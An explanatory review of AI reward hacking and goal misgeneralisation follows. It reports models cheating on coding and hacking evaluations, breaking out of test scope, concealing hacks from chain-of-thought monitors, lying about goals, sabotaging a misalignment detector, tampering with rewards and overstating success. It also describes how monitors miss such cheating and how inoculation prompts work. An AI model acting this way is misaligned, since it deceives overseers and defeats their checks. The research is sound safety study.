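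In ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, whereas *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found more cheating as its text-based games got harder. The two results are compatible. In the games, greater difficulty prevents the model from succeeding honestly but leaves the planted loophole open. ImpossibleBench's impossible tasks can never be solved honestly, so a harder task only means that the model has to understand more code before it can cheat.

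A pass shows that a model violated the written instructions, but not that it did so knowingly. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 followed a faulty test and said this kept the software compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misread the task.

### Cheating in cybersecurity tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in hacking tests. In each test, the model must attack a simulated computer system, within stated limits, to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as going outside the task's scope, or breaking its explicit rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Examples include searching the internet for the solution and attacking the machine that runs the test.

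Every model AISI tested tried to cheat in at least some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs per model. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, matter a good deal.

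AISI accidentally made one of its tasks impossible to solve. The model attempting it tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems by writing and running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly sought to understand how the test's scorer worked.

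The models in AISI's study were less forthcoming than o3. When asked, they did not consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules, which is plausible in a test that permits some kinds of hacking and forbids others. METR had also asked a narrower question, about a plan o3 had just produced. Together, the studies show that models can sometimes recognise a hack as unwanted, but evaluators can't rely on them to report it.

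Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, doesn't reliably reveal cheating. In AISI's runs, the models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

AISI therefore used another language model to review the transcripts, and it describes the resulting rates as lower bounds. ImpossibleBench gives an idea of how much such a monitor can miss, because its runs could pass only by breaking the specification. Its monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the self-contained problems but only 42–65% on the software repairs. AISI's monitor may do better, because AISI refined it and checked it against known examples. But if a monitor caught only half of all attempts, a reported rate of 12% would mean a true rate of 24%.

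### How gaming distorts measurements of capability

A model that cheats on a test may seem more capable than it is. The clearest example is METR's attempt to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR (2026) reports that it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

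| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating runs as failures can underestimate a model's ability, since the model might have solved the task honestly, and counting them as successes can overestimate it. Discarding the runs avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

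Other benchmarks have the same problem. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking their access to Hugging Face, where many of the benchmarks were available, lowered performance by about 15%. According to Rogero, Cursor, which makes coding software, had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of software repairs. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Looking up an existing fix may be sensible in ordinary programming, so it counts as gaming here only because the benchmark is meant to measure whether the agent can work out the fix itself.

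### What a low rate can mean

The widest recent comparison is the Frontier Hazard Tracker from Gray Swan, an AI security company. It scores models on 17 benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking over 25 scenarios. According to press reports from December 2026, including iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and an article by Fakti.bg, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward hacking rate, at 0.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. iAfrica based its article on reporting by TechCrunch, so its agreement with Fakti.bg doesn't independently confirm the figures.

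A gap between 4% and 60% is too large to attribute to chance in a few runs, and it suggests that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour, at least in scenarios like these. The small differences among the top models are much less informative. If the scenarios count equally, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%, so a single scenario could account for the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

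Gray Swan also has commercial ties to companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among Gray Swan's clients, and notes that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Since Google and xAI are clients too, the ties don't obviously explain the ranking.

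The falling rates reported for Anthropic's Opus models are not good evidence of progress, because the three evaluators used different tasks and different definitions. Rogero reports that METR caught Claude Opus 4.6 attempting to hack in about 80% of its runs on an early version of one benchmark. AISI's figure for Opus 4.7 is 9.1%, and Gray Swan's for Opus 5.5 is 4.1%. Changing the tasks and tools can have a large effect even on a single model. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5's rate went from 2.9% to 76% when they changed. Even a single evaluator's records may not be comparable. CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, searched its old test logs and confirmed several kinds of cheating, but it warns that the logs for different benchmarks cover different models and different numbers of runs.

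Evaluators also tend to choose scenarios in which models are likely to cheat, since a test that never catches anything is of little use. Anthropic's warning about its own searches for misbehaviour applies here too. If researchers refine a scenario by testing it on certain models, another model may look better only because nobody has found the version that would lead it to misbehave.

A low rate may also reflect what a model has learned about tests. Developers know what the common tests of reward hacking look like, and a model trained on similar ones may behave well only on those tests. Nothing in the press reports suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra on Gray Swan's scenarios. But OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The report also found that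 it was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Its 0.8% rate is therefore weaker evidence than the same rate would be for a model that could not tell a test from real work.

In 2025, METR warned that if developers penalise the hacks they can detect, models may learn to hack undetected. In 2026, it was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it could become *more* worried if later models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

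Records of ordinary use avoid some of these problems, because nobody designed the situations to elicit gaming. Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce found high rates of both and judged nearly 2% of the sessions severe. That figure covers more than specification gaming, though, because an agent can overstate its success without exploiting any score.

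## What goal does a system learn from its reward?

Rates of gaming measure how models behave in situations that evaluators have tried. To predict their behaviour elsewhere, we need to know what they learned to pursue in training, and we can't determine that from their rewards. Correct scores can fit two goals equally well, as in the task with the coloured spheres.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem in terms that apply to any kind of machine learning. Training looks for a setting of the system's parameters that scores well on the training data. If two settings both score well but lead to different behaviour later, the training score gives no reason to prefer the one the designers would want. Which one training finds then depends on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values, and on the system's inductive biases, the kinds of solution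 that its design and training method favour.

### A definition of goal misgeneralisation

A formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two rewards. Let R be a reward that correctly expresses the intended objective, and R′ some other reward. Write J_R(π, E) for the total that policy π can expect under R in the training environments E, and J*_R(E) for the most that any policy could expect there. In training, the policy is near-optimal for both rewards:

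$$J_R(\pi, E) \approx J^*_R(E) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{R'}(\pi, E) \approx J^*_{R'}(E)$$

In the later environments E′, it is near-optimal only for R′:

$$J_R(\pi, E') \ll J^*_R(E') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{R'}(\pi, E') \approx J^*_{R'}(E')$$

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call R′ the agent's behavioural objective.

These conditions are too easy to satisfy by themselves. Whatever an agent does, even if it walks into a wall for the rest of the game, someone can write a reward that pays for exactly that. Langosco and colleagues therefore also require the policy to act as though it had a goal. They take the path τ that the policy follows through a new environment and ask how probable it would be if it came from an agent, and how probable if it came from a "device", meaning a policy that isn't optimising anything. The first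 probability is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

where η_agt(R) is how plausible each possible goal R was beforehand. The device probability is a similar sum over possible policies. On this definition, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable for an agent than for a device.

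The researchers tried the calculation in a small grid where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. One policy kept going to the square where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave it a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. Another had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting square changed, and its probability was 0.07. The method needs a list of possible goals and a plausibility for each. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that these are hard to supply for larger problems, where the calculation also becomes intractable.

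Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that doesn't assume reinforcement learning. They also require that the system could still achieve the intended goal in the new setting, with a little tuning if necessary. Otherwise a system that had simply lost an ability would count as having the wrong goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, and a coin lies at the far right with obstacles in between. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle and dies, when it gets the coin, or after 1,000 steps. Only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on many different ones and can't rely on a memorised route.

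Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels of this kind, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to a random place that the character could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, since the agents had received it only for getting the coin. But during training, running right had always led to the coin, so the agents had never lost any reward by ignoring it.

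The number of coins collected can hide this failure, because a character running right will bump into some of them. *CoinRun* (2023), which mainly studies an agent that does retrieve the moved coin, reports that a standard agent got it in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, which indicates how often an agent gets the coin without seeking it, got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's small lead may only reflect its skill at staying alive.

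When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it, and more random placement helped further. The original levels had varied a great deal in layout and difficulty, but not in the coin's position relative to the end of the level, so they couldn't distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". The remedy is easy for designers who know which two goals their training data don't distinguish, but they have to think of the wrong goal before they can build levels that rule it out.

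In another of the team's experiments, an agent in a maze earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They excluded trials in which the red line blocked the way, and in the remaining 102 the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether it misgeneralised depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things, because the training data favoured neither goal.

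### Why the wrong goal may be easier to learn

Because more than one goal fits the data, the system's biases affect which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended objective, because the proxies depend on simpler features or offer more frequent signs of progress. Simplicity bias is a preference for simpler patterns among those that fit the data.

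*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an example from medical imaging that involves no agent. A network that was meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the image. Knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia if the disease is more common among one hospital's patients than another's. A hospital's visible marks are also presumably easier for a network to pick up than the signs of disease in a lung. Such a network could do well on further X-rays from the same hospitals and fail at a new one, although every diagnosis in its training data was correct.

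How often a signal appears can have a similar effect. In a maze game that Langosco and colleagues built, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that concentrated on finding keys did well. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

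Simplicity is a less satisfying explanation when nobody can measure it in advance. It isn't obvious whether "yellow" or "diagonal line" is simpler for a neural network, and inferring that yellow is simpler because the agent chose it is circular. Langosco and colleagues leave open which proxies agents are most likely to learn, which designers would need to know to predict a failure.

A system can also learn the wrong goal despite some evidence against it in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent gained one point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points, but each shield destroyed one monster on contact and was then used up. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields made sense. In test episodes of 200 steps,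 the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples.

The agent's training rewards did distinguish the two goals, since it earned points for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields would have done well enough in a 25-step episode, so training did little to teach it the difference. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, whose experience included the time after the monsters had gone, behaved correctly.

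An agent can create the new setting itself by becoming more skilled. In another of Shah and colleagues' simulations, an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always an improvement, so its rewards were consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to hold back. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees could not return after the last one fell, the agent drove them extinct and could not recover through further learning.

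### What a language model learns by cheating

The goals that fit a language model's rewards can be much broader than "go right", because the model has learned about people, rules and wrongdoing from vast amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model began to misbehave on topics unrelated to code. For example, it suggested that a bored user try taking expired medicines, and its tips for making money involved theft and violence. Researchers call this spread from one kind of bad behaviour to many "emergent misalignment".

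*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, gives evidence that reward hacking can have a similar effect. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and they then looked at what else had changed.

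The model had begun to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained or instructed it to deceive. In one test, the researchers asked for help with the code of the safety study itself, and the model produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. In another, they asked about its goals, and it reasoned privately that it should hide its real aim of hacking Anthropic's servers and give what it called a "plausible lie" about wanting to help people. After training with human feedback, the model appeared aligned in conversation but remained misaligned in programming tasks.

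The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions the model received during training. Prompts that allowed or encouraged hacking led to much less misalignment, while strict warnings against hacking led to far more. The researchers call the permissive approach inoculation prompting, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses it when training its Claude models, as a safeguard in case hacks go undetected.

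*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives the wording of a similar set of prompts. The most permissive one asks the model to hack whenever it can, because this will help researchers find weaknesses in their training environments. A milder one makes passing the grading script the only goal and treats the task description as a guide. The next is neutral, and the one after that describes hacks as undesirable. The strictest adds that only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would use them.

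The proposed explanation is that permission breaks the link between hacking and wrongdoing. A model that has permission to exploit a test isn't disobeying when it does so. If exploiting the test is prohibited, the model earns reward for disobeying, and training then strengthens whatever makes disobedience more likely, which may include a general readiness to deceive. The rewarded behaviour is similar in both cases but fits different goals. The model also learns from the prompt, so the two sets of training data are not identical, but a designer who looked only at which actions earned reward would have missed the prompt's effect.

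Inoculation might work for a less encouraging reason, which is that the model learns to misbehave only when the prompt permits it and then looks safe in tests without that prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. If inoculation does this, the bad behaviour appears in fewer situations, but developers would still have to find out which ones.

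Changing a model's general beliefs about reward hacking does not seem to be an adequate substitute for permitting it in the prompt. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with aligned behaviour, then on coding problems with known loopholes, adapted from ImpossibleBench. The documents did not protect the model from emergent misalignment. As the study's title suggests, the model may have learned to repeat the claim without using it to interpret its own behaviour.

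In a separate comparison of methods, *Steering RL Training* found that inoculation gave only modest protection against learning to hack, with highly variable results and some loss of performance. MacDiarmid and colleagues found a different benefit, which is that an inoculated model may keep hacking without becoming deceptive in other ways.

### A model that misbehaves for a grader

A larger experiment at Anthropic produced a narrower kind of misalignment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models, on 80 production environments that they knew were hackable. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), either monitoring had caught a model hacking the environment in a real training run, or a quality review had found a way to hack it. The researchers wanted to see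 what might have happened if the company had not tried to remove such flaws.

They tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises, some of which drew on the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Another language model simulated the response to every action, so the attacks affected no real systems. Hacker-Opus left the area it was supposed to stay in and attacked internal systems and those of outside organisations to look for an answer key. In other tests, it was willing to tamper with its own reward function, give dangerous advice about biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and evade safety monitoring so it could cheat. Its reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

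The same model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or when no misaligned action would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. According to Astral Codex Ten, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot or to "go rogue", but the researchers could get it to do such things by adding a prompt about grading and making a grader clearly visible.

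Before the additional training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in these exercises, which is evidence that the training caused the change. Anthropic also ran its public models through the cybersecurity simulations, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The company suspects that flawed training environments contributed to the real incidents involving its own models, but it does not think cheating in training was the only cause.

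Both models trained on hackable tasks, but MacDiarmid and colleagues' model learned something closer to "deceive and sabotage", while Hacker-Opus learned something closer to "do whatever this grader rewards". The two studies used different starting models and environments, so the difference has no single obvious cause. Astral Codex Ten suggests a possible explanation by analogy with the insecure-code experiment, in which a model could write bad code for a user's cybersecurity class without misbehaving elsewhere. Perhaps Hacker-Opus came to treat hacking as a legitimate way to get through training, and so did not misbehave more generally. This would be inoculation without a prompt, but it is still a conjecture.

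Hacker-Opus's good behaviour in ordinary tests is only partly reassuring. Qi and colleagues say its misalignment is very hard to detect with normal alignment evaluations. A model that does whatever it expects a grader to reward will be honest if it expects the grader to reward honesty, so a good result can't show which goal produced it.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate some of these possibilities. They define reward-seeking as a tendency for behaviour to depend on what the model believes its grader rewards. To measure it, they make two copies of a model and train each on invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards some feature f of the model's output, and a developer who prefers the opposite. The other set swaps the two preferences. In one test, f was a compact way of building a list in the programming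 language Python, and the opposite was to build it with a loop. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where G is the grader's preference, D the developer's, and rate_f how often the model's output has the feature f relative to its opposite. A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows the developer a negative gap. A model that has merely read a lot about lists and now uses them more often would do so in both copies, so the effect cancels out.

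Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over training. When they instead set other authorities against each other, with no grader, the gap stayed comparatively flat and near zero. The latest version's honesty also depended much more than an early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. These were intermediate versions, so the result doesn't show that the released o3 behaved the same way.

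The same gap rose from 33 points to 86 when researchers deliberately trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to hack, although it changed far less in a second model, Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) suggests that a sudden rise in the gap could warn developers that a grader has started to reward something they did not intend, but says this use needs further validation.

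Another experiment changed a model's internal activity instead of its beliefs. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes pushing the activity of Qwen3.6-27B in the direction associated with automatic grading rather than evaluation by a person. This affected violent actions, falsehoods and reward hacking in safety tests, though the researchers say they are unsure how to interpret the effect.

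### Does the system have a goal, or only its behaviour?

None of these results requires the system to represent a goal internally. Shah and colleagues say a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well, and they explicitly require no internal representation or desire. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* similarly defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, whether or not it represents reward internally.

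*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes the stronger claim that advanced systems could learn misaligned goals that they represent internally and that carry over to situations beyond their training. Representing a goal and planning towards it could lead a system to find new means when the old ones stop working. A goal that only summarises past behaviour gives no basis for predicting this, and may stop fitting as soon as circumstances change.

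CoinRun shows that it can be hard to tell what goal even a small network has learned. The training method used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images, with and without a visible coin, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall. They then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

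The actor and the critic trained together on the same rewards but learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin. Before the experiment with the wall, "go right" and "go to the wall" both described the actor's behaviour. An observer who infers a goal from behaviour therefore has the same problem as a system that infers one from rewards, because several goals fit the evidence so far. A new test can rule out some of them, but only if someone has thought of a situation in which they would lead to different behaviour.

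For language models, the dispute is partly about how flexible their behaviour is. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from the flexible pursuit of reward. A model that keeps using an irritating style after a user has repeatedly objected is probably not trying to please that user. The style looks like a habit that earned reward in training and persists where it no longer serves any purpose. On this account, many of the faults people see in everyday use are reflexes, and they are weak evidence of whether the model would carry out a long, deliberate attack on a grader.

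One of the researchers behind the contrastive measurements replied that the evidence across models increasingly goes against this account, and that models often hack their rewards in ordinary coding work too. Nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but thinks how much they do so depends on context. The two therefore disagree less than the exchange suggests. A reflex would not reverse when a model's beliefs about the grader reversed, so Højmark and colleagues' results are good evidence that models pursue what the grader wants with some flexibility. The results don't show that every fault has this cause, or that models continue this pursuit when they see no grader.

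John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered a possible explanation in a comment on the post. If a model can easily guess how a grader works, it may learn to do anything that raises the score. When tasks are realistic and grading is more complex, guessing is harder, and the easiest way to earn reward may be to do what the user wants. A single model trains on both kinds of task and could learn a different lesson from each.

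Even when a model pursues a goal flexibly, it can be unclear what that goal is. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Hacker-Opus seemed to pursue reward only on its current task, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it sought reward beyond that. But a model that also pursued later rewards might behave identically in a test that ends when the task does.

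## What is model splintering, and how does concept extrapolation respond to it?

According to Franklin and colleagues, people before the 20th century defined death as the heart stopping. This was easy to check, and the other features of death came with it, such as the person never responding again and the brain starting to decay. Then medicine advanced, and someone whose heart had stopped could be up and walking the next day. An AI police officer trained on the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. People now generally define death as brain death, and they would have to change the definition again if doctors learned to heal or rebuild brains.

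The old definition of death resembles the goal "go right" in CoinRun, which also worked until going right no longer led to the coin. But CoinRun's designers knew they wanted the agent to get the coin. Before heart surgery, people had little reason to decide which feature of death was essential, so they had no existing answer for a better-trained system to learn.

Franklin and colleagues claim that all human concepts except mathematical ones are bundles of correlated features. A word such as "death" fits less well when those features stop occurring together. The claim is sweeping, and they support it mainly with examples, such as parliaments that clarify legal terms when new situations arise. Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, who could have strong political preferences without having to rank Croatia against Yugoslavia until the country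 broke up.

If a reward, goal or preference depends on concepts that break down during model splintering, it can have several conflicting extensions. This is called reward splintering, or value splintering. Concept extrapolation responds to model splintering by extending a concept while preserving as much of its meaning as possible, and value extrapolation does the same for a reward or goal. If a hospital had given an AI the goal of preventing deaths, heart transplants would have splintered both the AI's concept of death and its goal. Rewriting the goal in terms of brain death would be value extrapolation.

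Values need separate treatment because we can't test them against the world. Physicists could drop the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, once their theories worked without it. An AI might find that it can predict the world atom by atom without the concept "human", but we wouldn't want it to drop humans from its goals. Armstrong argues that value extrapolation must keep something in the role of "human" even after the concept stops being useful for prediction.

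In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Armstrong describes splintering as a continuum. At one end are questions with one trivial answer, such as whether a car is still a car after someone paints it a new colour. At the other end are changes of ontology, meaning changes in the basic kinds of thing that a model takes to exist. Concepts also differ in how many plausible successors they have. Energy in Newton's physics has one clear successor in relativity, while the everyday idea of temperature has at least two, a quantity in physics and the feeling of heat or cold that neuroscience studies.

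### A formal definition

Armstrong's formalism from 2020 represents a model of the world as

$$M = \{F, E, Q\}$$

where F is a set of features, E the set of environments in which the model applies, and Q a probability distribution. A feature is anything that can be true or false of the world or take a value in it. *Technical model refinement formalism* gives the examples "the universe is open" and "the temperature is 250K in room 3, at 12:01". An environment is a possible combination of feature values. Q supplies the predictions, as the probability of some features given others. In the ideal gas model, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, the environments are those near standard conditions, and Q expresses the law that relates the four quantities.

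A second model M\* = {F\*, E\*, Q\*} is a refinement of M if it covers everything that M covered and predicts it at least as well, by some standard of accuracy and simplicity. The comparison requires a map q from a subset of the new environments, E\*₀, to the old ones. Every old environment must correspond to at least one new environment and may correspond to many. For example, the van der Waals equations improve on the ideal gas law by accounting for the space a gas's molecules occupy, which varies from gas to gas. A litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure was a single environment in the old model. In the new one it could be a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen, and q maps both to "a litre of gas".

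Now suppose an AI has a reward R that someone defined in the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward R\* in the new model that satisfies

$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*)) \quad \text{for every } e^* \in E^*_0$$

The new reward, R\*, must agree with the old one wherever the old one applied. This requirement does not constrain R\* in environments outside E\*₀, which have no counterpart in the old model. A *natural* refactoring must also meet some condition of simplicity or naturalness. The move from M to M\* splinters the reward if it has several natural refactorings that disagree.

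*Technical model refinement formalism* has a slightly broader definition, under which a reward splinters whenever it has either no natural refactoring or more than one. Armstrong told AXRP that the ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successors in modern physics, although the prediction that a rock thrown into a pond will fall carried over easily.

The same definition works for concepts that are not rewards. One can test whether a feature splinters by defining a reward that equals 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and checking whether that reward splinters.

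### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong's main worked example uses imaginary objects borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment. Rubes are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night and contain palladium. Bleggs are furred blue eggs that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. A person who identifies rubes by colour alone trains an AI to count them. The AI can also perceive texture, shape and glow.

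All four features coincide in training, so the AI could be counting red objects, smooth objects, cubes, dark objects or some mixture of these. Write R_red for the reward that counts red objects, and similarly for the others. Every reward of the form

$$\alpha R_{\text{red}} + \beta R_{\text{smooth}} + \gamma R_{\text{cube}} + \delta R_{\text{dark}}, \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma + \delta = 1$$

gives each rube 1 and each blegg 0, which matches the person's labels perfectly. The rewards disagree only about objects that mix the features.

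| Object | Colour only | Texture only | Shape only | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Red, furred, dark egg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Armstrong uses a red, furred, dark egg with vanadium inside as his ambiguous case. Most people would probably hesitate over it too.

The weights can also be negative. Armstrong considers an AI that has learned weights of 1 for cubes, 0.5 each for smoothness and darkness, and −1 for red. These sum to one, so the AI makes no mistakes in training, although its weight for red has the wrong sign. It can even score a rube correctly when it sees only the colour, because Q tells it that a red object is almost certainly a smooth, dark cube. But a smooth, dark cube that was blue would score 2, so an AI pursuing this reward would do better to paint its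 rubes blue.

A richer model doesn't necessarily splinter a reward. If the AI learns to distinguish red from reddish-purple, but all the reddish-purple objects are smooth, dark cubes, the natural refactorings of the reward still agree about every object it will meet. The reward splinters only in an environment where the features separate, though a single furred rube among a billion ordinary ones is enough to meet the definition. Armstrong would therefore prefer to measure how much a reward has splintered, with some tolerance for small disagreements.

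A reward can splinter over a feature that neither the AI nor its trainer considered during training. If the AI later learns to detect metals, it can look back and find that all its training rubes contained palladium, while many of the rubes it now meets contain vanadium. Being able to find such features later would be an advantage over the remedy for CoinRun, which works only if designers think of the wrong goal in advance. However, the system must be able to redescribe its training data in new terms and compare the result with its present surroundings.

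Armstrong also recommends comparing each new model directly with the training environment, however many intermediate models the system has passed through, because two natural refactorings in a row do not always combine into one natural refactoring. Suppose an AI that perceives only colour moves from training to a wider world where some cubes are blue. The natural extension of its reward is to keep counting red objects. When it then learns to perceive shape, the natural extension is still to count red objects. Neither step looks ambiguous, but comparing the final model directly with training shows that the original reward could equally have been for cubes.

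### What makes an extension natural?

The definition depends on the word "natural", because without it every change of model would splinter every reward. For example, a reward could count all red objects except one particular rube that the AI has not yet observed. This reward agrees with the old one throughout training, as do countless others with an arbitrary exception. Philosophers know the problem from Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. All the emeralds observed before that date fit "grue" as well as "green".

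Filan pressed this point on AXRP with an example about the Bitcoin blockchain, a shared record of transactions that gets longer almost every day. He wants a high bank balance, but all the evidence for this comes from times when the blockchain was shorter than it will be tomorrow. The evidence also fits a preference for a high balance until the blockchain reaches some length and a low one after that. Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly and that the number of possible extensions is huge and growing, but said that the number of useful and acceptable ones is not. He argued that if Filan had such a preference, it should show in what he says and does. If it didn't, Armstrong would ignore the possibility of a reversal, as people ignore similar hypotheses about the physical world.

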